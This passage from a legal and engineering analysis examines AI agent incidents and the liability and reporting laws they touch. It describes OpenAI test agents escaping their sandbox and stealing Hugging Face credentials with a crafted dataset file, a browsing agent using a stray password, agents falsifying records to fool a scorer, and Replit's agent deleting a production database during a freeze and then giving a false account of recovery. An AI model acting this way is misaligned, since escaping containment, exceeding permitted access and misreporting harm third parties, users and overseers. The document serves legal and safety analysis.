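An engineer who uses the taxonomy therefore has to trace the login back to some human's fault. The obvious candidate is the developer's decision to reward persistence in training, which would count as a deliberate, nonmalicious development fault because it trades some safety for usefulness. This approach is often sensible, since people can change a decision about training. But it would give the same classification to an agent that logs in by mistake and one that writes down the limit before logging in, though they may need different repairs.

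The paper did predict unexpected challenges as systems outgrew people's ability to understand them. These might include "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### One intrusion, two boundaries

In this taxonomy, one system's failure becomes an external fault for the next system, so the classification of an event depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Two reasonable boundaries lead to very different classifications of the Hugging Face intrusion.

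One possible boundary encloses OpenAI's test system, including the agents, their sandboxes and the service that supplied software packages. The system was supposed to measure the agents' hacking skills without letting them out. According to OpenAI, on 9 July an agent took full control of the machine that hosted its sandbox, and another did the same later that night. The second agent then tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls and got around them through a flaw in the package service. The research model had also trained during the earlier weeks when agents could use a message board and reach the internet.

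Now suppose the boundary encloses Hugging Face. Its servers read the datasets that people upload and show previews of them. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset file containing pointers to files on the server that would read it. While preparing a preview, the server followed the pointers and sent back its configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems.

| | Boundary around OpenAI's test system | Boundary around Hugging Face |
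|---|---|---|
| Fault | A flaw in the package service, and training that made agents more likely to exploit one | A file built to trick the server, and a server that followed its pointers |
| Error | An agent holds access outside its sandbox | The server treats its own secret files as part of a dataset |
| Failure | Agents reach the internet and attack another company | Hugging Face gives out credentials and loses control of servers |
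| Category | Failure of containment and training | Deliberate attack from outside |
| What to fix | Isolate the tests and change the training | Stop servers following such pointers and replace the credentials |

Strictly speaking, the attack on Hugging Face is not a malicious fault in the taxonomy, because no human meant to harm the company. But Hugging Face needed the same defences as it would against a criminal. The agents sought confidential information, which is one of the three goals that Avižienis and colleagues list for malicious faults, and they built the file to deceive the server.

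The choice of boundary affects how people talk about responsibility, though neither boundary is the correct one. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation, which is how the event looks from inside its test system. A lawyer who accepts that description will ask whether OpenAI took enough care. One who starts from Hugging Face's side will look for an intruder but, because the intruder was a program, will have trouble naming a defendant with the necessary intent. OpenAI's choice of boundary does not reduce its engineering duties, because the taxonomy defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and for the environment, and Hugging Face was part of the test system's environment.

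In the Tempe crash, the fault also depends on where the system boundary is drawn. If the system is only the driving software, the fault is in the design. If it includes the car and its operator, Vasquez was the safeguard that failed. If it includes Uber's whole test programme, her distraction was a predictable result of having one person watch a machine that usually worked. The NTSB considered all three, but the criminal case was only about Vasquez.

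### Newer labels

AI engineers have added labels such as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. OpenAI lists it among the lessons of the incident and describes it as a common problem in training and evaluations. Engineers who apply this label look for fixes in the scoring and the training. They might remove impossible tasks, reward an agent for admitting that it is stuck, or check how it obtained an answer.

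This label fits the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, but it accounts for little of the containment failure. Better scoring would have weakened the motive for the break-in but left the package service just as vulnerable. The label also fits the timber agent poorly, because nobody was scoring it during the job and the figures it delivered were right. It did wrong by taking them from behind a login page. Earlier training may have taught it to value results over rules, but that is a guess without evidence from that training.

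Security teams use *insider threat* for employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access. Applying the label to an agent moves the boundary again, placing the agent inside the company but outside the part that the company trusts. This fits what happened inside OpenAI quite well, since agents built their first message board in May with a shared login that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. The usual remedies are to limit each agent to the access its task requires, require a second approval for risky actions, and have somebody review the logs who can withdraw access quickly.

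Other parts of an insider-threat programme, such as reference checks and threats of dismissal or prosecution, do not restrain a model. Requiring a second approval also works less well if the approver is a copy of the same model, since it may share the same inclinations. Nearly all the agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for a while joined the attack, so a second agent might well have approved it.

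The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put "rogue agents" last among its ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The entry describes malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorized scope. OpenAI's agents left their scope, but no outsider had compromised them, and the older taxonomy cannot be used to determine whether they were malicious. The entry is more useful for its advice on handling an agent that has strayed for any reason, which is to monitor its behaviour, isolate it and shut it down. OpenAI needed these measures, because its alert came only after the attack had ended. They don't change how agents are trained, however, so the next agent might also exceed its scope.

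In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents. In it, NIST asks how organizations can apply existing identity standards so that systems can identify which agent is acting, on whose behalf and with what permissions. For an engineer, this means giving each agent its own credentials with narrow permissions and keeping records that link each action to the agent and the people behind it. OpenAI's shared login was a clear example of what to avoid, and OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, just before the intrusion.

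But better identity controls at OpenAI would not have stopped the agents from using other people's credentials. On 10 July one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and Hugging Face's servers treated anyone who used them as the account holder. Avižienis and colleagues define accountability in terms of the identity of "the person who performed an operation". For an agent, a useful record would also have to identify the company running it. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but at first it could not tell whose system it was.

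## The Replit database deletion and product liability

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent already had the access it needed to delete the data, without a stolen password or a software flaw, and his instruction was the only safeguard. An engineer can call such disobedience a functional insufficiency even if every component worked, but a victim who wants compensation without proving that anyone was careless has to persuade a court that it was a defect.

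### The deletion

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. That month he was trying out Replit, a service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. This practice is known as vibe coding, and Replit called itself "The safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). At first Lemkin liked Replit so much that he didn't mind running up more than $600 in extra charges in three and a half days.

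He had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was not to change anything. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) also mentions a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them. Around 18 July he discovered that the agent had deleted his application's live production database. According to Dhaka Stream, it held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

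The freeze was an instruction that no technical control enforced. The agent had working access to the production database, which Replit did not automatically keep separate from the development database. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such a service. Seconds later, he said, the agent broke the freeze again. After *Van Buren*, probably no one violates the CFAA when an agent with valid access breaks this kind of instruction.

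When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, it replied that it had (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands, panicked when its queries came back empty, and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds."

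This apparent confession to a knowing scope violation is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face transcripts, which recorded the agents' reasoning as they acted. Replit's agent gave its account afterwards, in reply to a question that already contained the accusation, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that models concede readily when questioned. The remark about months of work is also doubtful, since Lemkin had started using Replit less than two weeks earlier. It is fairly clear that he had given the instruction and that the agent acted against it, but it is uncertain whether the agent recognized this before it ran the command, because its reasoning from that moment isn't public.

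The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He tried a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback would reverse database changes. The agent may have made up its answer or lacked the information. If Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding, the false answer might have harmed him more than the deletion.

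Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". By 23 July he had announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode in which customers could talk to the agent without risking their code. Lemkin kept using the service for a while, and no lawsuit seems to have followed.

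### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products. Its 1985 predecessor did the same, but people disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and its explanatory recitals add that this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, so a service like Replit's would qualify. The directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also does not treat information as a product, so the agent's deletion of a database is easier to bring under the directive than its false statement about the rollback.

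The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive was to cover only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

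Replit's 2025 agent therefore stays under the old rules, at least in its original form. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a later modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. The change would have to be substantial. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, this means it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Replacing an agent's model with a much more capable one might meet that test, but a routine bug fix would not.

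Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In late summer 2026, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five had made no known progress, including Spain (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a company directly under the directive, because directives bind states. A court there would apply existing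 national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

### Manufacturers and defects

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else make it, or sells it under their own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company that puts its brand on an agent others developed counts as the manufacturer. Replit built its agent on other companies' models, and the developer of such a model could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The victim could then claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can turn to an importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, but a cloud service bought directly from California may have neither.

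The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that makes a product for its own use, as OpenAI did with the internal research model that attacked Hugging Face. But a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. OpenAI could probably use that defence for a model it was only testing.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect in light of all the circumstances. Several of the circumstances listed in the article would count against a company in Replit's position. A court would consider how the company presents the product, and Replit presented its service as the safest of its kind. It would also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and vibe coding tools are meant to take orders in plain language.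 If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court would also consider its failure to do so, which could apply to a planning-only mode that let the agent delete something.

Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. If an agent keeps notes on past jobs and stops asking before deletions because its owner has always approved them, its maker could not defend it by showing that it asked every time on the day of sale. Replit's agent fits this factor less well, because nothing suggests that it had learned to ignore freezes after its release. However, under a more general recital, a manufacturer should remain liable for a product designed with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour". A model can behave unexpectedly without learning anything new, and a court could rely on this recital to reject the excuse that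 the behaviour was unexpected.

A product can be defective under European law even if it meets its specification. A functional insufficiency like the one in Uber's test car can therefore be a defect if it makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect.

### Proof, defences and the limits on damage

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be hard with only screenshots of what an agent wrote. But once the claim is plausible, the defendant has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. A court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The most useful evidence about an agent would be its reasoning before the act, the log of its commands, and any tests of how often the model ignores instructions. The disclosure duty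 is a big change in countries where litigants see little of each other's files. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the document production its courts could already order.

Courts must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The deletion seems somewhat similar to that example, since even Replit's chief executive thought it should never be possible. But the presumption is meant for cases where nobody seriously disputes the defect, and Replit could argue that its agent was supposed to run database commands and that the dispute is about whether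 it misjudged one.

A different presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, fits agents better. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

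A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence is not available if the defect lies in software or updates that the manufacturer controls, so it offers little to a company that runs an agent on its own servers. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This second defence does not cover known defects, even if nobody can fix them, so the incidents of 2025 and 2026 have made it implausible for agents that ignore instructions. Countries may also withhold it altogether, as Finland does.

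The limits on what damage qualifies for compensation protect software companies far more than the defences do. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for financial loss alone. ActuIA contrasts these rules with JPMorgan Chase's October announcement that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

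The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses them privately too. It excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work. If an agent ruined a laptop that a teacher used for both lessons and family emails, she could claim for the laptop but not for the lesson plans on it.

### American product liability

Each American state has its own product liability law, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of that law by the American Law Institute. The Restatement lists three kinds of defect.

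| Kind of defect | What the claimant has to show | How a claim over the deletion might go |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departed from its intended design, however careful its maker was | The agent was meant to obey the freeze and did not |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | Replit could have kept the agent out of the production database |
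| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Replit could have told customers that it had no way to enforce a freeze |

Courts will probably treat the flaw behind the deletion as a design defect, because every customer uses the same model with the same tendency, and a flaw that all copies share is normally a matter of design. A claimant would prefer to call it a manufacturing defect, since he would not then have to describe a better design. That argument has some support. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent might respect a freeze ninety-nine times and break it the next time, as one bottle in a batch might have a cracked neck.

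Some states, including California, also let a claimant prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test, which resembles the European one, suits an agent that deletes data after its user has told it not to, because consumers don't need an expert to tell them what to expect in that situation.

An American claimant can sometimes ask a jury to infer a defect without identifying it. The accident must be a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must show that other causes weren't solely responsible. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a claim against Toyota to proceed even though the experts could not identify a software fault behind a car's sudden acceleration. A customer whose agent wipes a database during a freeze could make a similar argument. The inference is weaker if the agent had permission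 to delete some things and chose the wrong ones, because a wrong choice in a difficult task can have causes other than a defect.

All of this assumes that an AI application is a product, but American courts have traditionally used that word only for tangible things. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. She sued the app's maker and Google, among others. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also let Garcia pursue the theory that Google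 had supplied a component.

The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it, since it is one trial judge's decision at an early stage of the case. Still, a claim over a deleted database should fit Conway's distinction more easily than Garcia's did, because Character.AI could argue that its chatbots' words were expression, while a command that erases data doesn't express an idea.

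### Can a deliberate act be a defect?

People don't usually describe a decision as a defect. If Lemkin had hired a programmer who wiped the database against orders, people would have said that the programmer broke his contract, not that he was defective. If an agency had sent him, they would have asked whether it had vetted him properly. A company could defend its agent similarly by arguing that it supplied a capable worker who made a bad choice. It could add that customers pay for initiative, and that an agent that gave up at every obstacle would be safe but nearly useless.

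The comparison with the programmer fails because Lemkin could have sued the programmer. Treating an agent's choice as an independent worker's would leave the victim with nobody to claim from. Product liability also depends little on how a machine came to do something. Uber's one-second braking delay was intended, but that made it no less dangerous. When an agent pursues a goal past a limit, that is how the product behaves, and somebody designed and sold that product. The defect is the design that lets the agent disregard the limit, and the agent's act is evidence of that defect.

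On this view, the agent's acknowledgment of the limit in its reasoning helps the claimant. In a product claim, unlike a hacking prosecution, that knowledge doesn't have to belong to a legal person. The acknowledgment shows that the instruction was clear enough, which makes it harder to blame the user. It also suggests a precaution, since software that monitors the agent's reasoning could pause the job when the agent writes that a freeze is in force and then prepares to delete something. The company also can't easily claim that the agent's choice was an independent cause that relieves it of responsibility, and California has barred defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

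A more serious objection is that a safer design may not exist. No developer knows how to train a model that always obeys. Even Anthropic's newer models sometimes took severely harmful actions in its simulated exercise. An American claimant who argues that the model should have been more obedient has to describe a reasonable alternative design, and "a model that follows instructions" only states the goal. If every available model has the same weakness, this argument will probably fail, however deliberate the act looks.

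But the customer bought more than a model, and Replit could have prevented the deletion with the same model by separating two databases, as careful software companies did long before AI agents. It announced that change within about five days of the deletion. American federal courts generally don't let a jury treat a later repair as proof of a defect, but they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies this. Replit could hardly deny it. The directive has a milder rule, that a later improvement doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective.

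The strength of the feasibility objection therefore depends on what the agent did. Few tasks require deleting a production database, so a confirmation step there would rarely interrupt the agent's work. The timber agent is a harder case because its job was to read websites, and a ban on all logins would also have kept it out of databases that the research firm paid for. The firm could have given it a list of approved accounts, but each such restriction makes the agent less useful at finding things nobody had thought of. A jury might reasonably decide that a browsing agent that occasionally misuses a password is still well designed.

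European law gives the claimant a better chance when no safer design exists, because Article 7 does not require there to be one. Suppose that even the best agents ignore an order to delete nothing once in every thousand jobs. A court could find that people are entitled to expect better, and companies would then have to pay for the damage from those failures or stop selling the product for that purpose. Placing this risk on manufacturers is partly the directive's purpose, though one can object that it makes them insurers against the limits of a technology. The recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

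A different weakness of a test based on expectations is that expectations can fall. Lemkin told Fortune afterwards that all AIs "lie" and that this is "as much a feature as a bug". If most people come to agree, a company might argue that the public expects nothing better, and the industry would benefit from its own bad record. Courts could resist that argument by relying on the words "entitled to expect", because people can be entitled to more than they have learned to put up with. Nobody knows yet how courts will use those words, and Nicolas likewise expects the practical effect on faulty software to become clear only with the first judgments.

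An agent's deliberate act can therefore show that the product is defective, and it usually should when an inexpensive technical limit would have stopped the agent. If stopping it would have required a better model, an American claimant will probably lose, but a European claimant has a fair argument.

### Who pays for SaaStr's loss

SaaStr would bear the loss under the directive, even if the deletion had happened in Berlin in 2027, because SaaStr is a business and the records were professional data. The rollback also restored the records, and under the recitals, data loss does not automatically count as a loss if the victim can recover the data at no cost. A self-employed designer who permanently lost her client list would also have no claim for it, because she used the list for work.

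Businesses in Europe must therefore rely on their contracts and on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October about bringing liability rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari said the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI and doesn't give SaaStr a claim for damages.

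American law reaches much the same result through the economic loss rule. Someone who loses only money because a product failed or damaged itself generally has to sue in contract, not tort. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, reasoning that commercial buyers can negotiate a warranty or insure against a product that doesn't work. Most states have some version of the rule.

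A buyer can still sue in tort if the product damages other property. SaaStr could argue that its records were other property because they described real people and companies and Replit had not sold them to it. This argument has some merit but is not very promising. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court applied the economic loss rule against a pharmacy whose computer system had failed and lost its data. SaaStr also got its records back, so its remaining loss was mostly working time, which is economic under any interpretation. Sweden's bill, by comparison, classifies data loss as purely economic but still provides compensation for it.

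SaaStr would have to rely on its contract. Software companies commonly disclaim most warranties and limit damages to roughly what the customer has paid, which in Lemkin's case might have been several hundred dollars. Replit's slogan about safety could support a claim for misleading advertising, although courts often dismiss such superlatives as sales talk. In either legal system, SaaStr would bear most of the loss, and the developer of the underlying model would probably pay nothing.

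### Who pays for lost family photos

Suppose a retired couple in Hamburg subscribe to a new household agent in January 2027. They ask it to remove duplicate files from their online storage and tell it to delete nothing until they have seen a list. The agent notes that it is supposed to wait for their approval. It then finds the storage almost full, deletes a folder containing the only copy of thirty years of family photos, and empties the recycle bin.

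Germany's new law should cover this. The couple are natural persons, the product reached the market after the starting date, and the photos were private. If they had used some of the photos to advertise a holiday flat they rented out, the company could argue that those files were partly professional and therefore excluded. The lack of a confirmation step before a permanent deletion looks like a defect, and the presumptions would help the couple if the company disputed it. The company could not rely on its terms of service, because the directive does not let contracts exclude liability to the injured person. A notice that agents can make mistakes wouldn't protect the company either, since a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

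The company that sold the agent under its name would have to pay. It might want the model's developer to share the cost, but the developer could argue that the defect lay in the design of the finished product, which is a defence for component makers. The company could also ask a court to reduce the award because the couple kept no backup. The directive allows a reduction for the victim's own fault, but many people think of online storage as their backup, so a court might not consider this negligent.

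The couple might still receive very little. They could recover their material losses, such as the fee of a data recovery specialist, and the new directive has dropped the old one's minimum of about €500 for property damage. But the photos themselves have almost no market value, and the directive leaves compensation for distress to national law. German law has mostly confined it to injuries to the person, such as harm to health, so if the photos are gone for good, the couple could easily win the case and get nothing for them.

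If they lived in Seattle, liability would be harder to establish. The court would have to follow *Garcia* in treating the agent as a product. The economic loss rule should be less of an obstacle than it was for SaaStr, because the photos existed long before the agent and were unrelated to it, but American courts disagree about whether data count as property for this purpose. The company's terms might also matter more, because the Restatement bars enforcement of disclaimers against people who suffer physical injury but gives no similar protection for property.

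The couple might do better on the amount of damages. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug* (1979), a family took 32 reels of home movies to a shop to be joined together, and the films were lost. The receipt limited the shop's liability to the cost of the film. Washington's Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit and upheld a $7,500 award based on the films' value to the family, excluding any unusual sentimental value. The case was about careless handling, not a defective product, but it suggests that a Washington court could value the couple's photos at more than the price of storing them.

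## Incident-reporting laws that describe AI conduct

A few newer statutes describe the conduct of the model itself, whereas the laws discussed so far require a lawyer to describe an agent's behaviour as either a person's act or a product flaw. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the state, including a model deceiving its own developer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. The European Union also has a reporting duty, worded more broadly. None of these laws attributes intent to a model, but some of their wording makes sense only if a model can act for a purpose.

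### Deceiving the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of an AI model mentions "explicit or implicit objectives". The bill uses the verb "intend" for developers, such as a company that intends to use that much computing power, but never for a model.

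A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four things count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
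- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Loss of control" describes the developer's situation. If someone is hurt, it doesn't matter whether the developer lost control because a server crashed, an operator made a mistake, or the model deliberately evaded its operators.

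The deception category describes a model's conduct and, in the words "to subvert", its purpose. A broken log that misled the developer would not qualify. Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors, but they probably wouldn't qualify either, because Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone. Applying the category requires someone to infer a model's purpose from its reasoning and behaviour, much as Anthropic's researchers did. This requirement is therefore similar to a mental element, although the only consequence is a report.

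Deception is also the only category that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

### If a human had done it

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

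This last phrase avoids the problem that an agent is not a person and so cannot commit a crime. The test is whether a human in the model's place would be guilty, so nobody has to find the model itself guilty.

It is less clear how much of the model to carry over to the imagined human. Suppose an agent handles payments for a company that manages flats. The company is short of cash, so the agent writes in its reasoning that the tenants' deposits aren't the company's to spend, then uses them to pay a bill. At another company, an agent makes the same payment because it has mistaken the deposit account for an ordinary one. A human in the first agent's place might well have committed theft, which requires an intent to take what belongs to someone else, while a human in the second agent's place would have made an honest mistake.

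If "conduct" means only the movement of money, the test cannot distinguish these cases. Assuming that the imagined human has whatever state of mind the crime requires would make both payments theft, and might make any fatal accident with an unsupervised machine murder. Assuming instead that a model has no state of mind to carry over would mean that no model could ever meet the test, so the test would have no effect.

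The most sensible reading is probably that the imagined human has the knowledge and aims that the model's reasoning and behaviour show. SB 53 does not say this explicitly, but it requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which counts against any reading that would give the test no effect.

SB 53 does not require comparing an agent's cyberattack to human conduct. When an agent breaks into a computer, nobody has to settle whether a person intended the access, which is where most arguments under the CFAA fail. But SB 53 does not define "cyberattack". The intrusion into Hugging Face was surely one, while the timber agent's single login with a stray password probably was not.

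The list of crimes is also short. It leaves out false reports to the police and vandalism, which is roughly what a human would have committed by wiping Lemkin's database on purpose.

In practice, the scale of harm matters far more than the comparison. An agent that stole $900 million from tenants would not meet the statutory definition of a catastrophe. The definition has more effect on what companies must look for in advance. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must cover models used only internally, including the risk that such a model evades the company's oversight.

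### Acting without a user's request

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) defined reportable incidents more broadly when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, a "safety incident" could be a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user".

This comes close to describing a scope violation, whether or not the model recognized the limit. On its own, it would cover far too much, since an agent writing a report on timber prices opens dozens of pages that nobody specifically requested. The act therefore also required "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

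According to the bill text from the New York State Senate, one route to critical harm was a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that, if done by a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The act thus named the mental elements that California's test leaves implicit. However, these were elements of the hypothetical human's crime, and the act did not explain how to identify their equivalent in a model.

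Most of this language is no longer in the act. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definitions. This removed the phrase about a user's request but kept the comparison with a human in California's form, which names four crimes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

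New York also kept a 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. This gives a company less room to delay a conclusion than California's rule does. Illinois defines a critical safety incident the same way as the other two states, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

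The repealed wording had one clear advantage when applied to agents, because it didn't depend on deception. Suppose two agents break out of a test and attack the same company. One falsifies its logs, while the other writes in its reasoning what it is about to do. If nobody is hurt, only the first might have to be reported under the present definition, although the second got out just as easily and did the same damage.

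### "Incident or malfunctioning" in the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. The definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
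- serious harm to property or the environment

Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance lists "unexpected behaviors" among its examples of an incident or malfunction, alongside misclassifications and downtime. This wording does not distinguish a system that breaks from one that pursues a goal past a limit. An agent that knowingly uses a stolen password would be in the same category as a program that mistakes one photograph for another. The category is crude, but it lets the company and the regulator avoid arguing about what the agent was trying to do.

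The duty attached to this definition, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, applies only to providers of high-risk systems on the EU market, such as software for screening job applicants. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The date doesn't affect the cases here, because none of the agents was a high-risk system.

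Article 55 contains a more relevant duty, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 23 September 2025 expressly exclude this duty. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, sets deadlines for these reports by type of harm. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to another computer.

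The code also lists tendencies that developers should consider when assessing a model's risks. One is lawlessness, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. This resembles California's comparison with a human but is much wider, since it covers legal duties in general and doesn't depend on a catastrophe. It would describe the timber agent fairly well. But lawlessness is a factor in assessing risk, and finding it in a model does not by itself trigger an incident report.

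### Which incidents were reportable?

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the hardest to classify. Nobody stole model weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category of SB 53 could apply. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

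In July, Arnold and Llerena went through the deception category and found every part of it uncertain. They noted that no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The reports of 26 August provided that evidence, describing agents experimenting with falsified records. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, but the scorer belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents anticipated, but that shouldn't matter, since a model can use deception to subvert monitoring that turns out not to exist.

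SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. It applies only to the deception category, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception, whereas ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Mission Local overstates the exclusion when it describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's internal use of the models also makes no difference, because the state's reporting form has to record whether an incident involved internal use.

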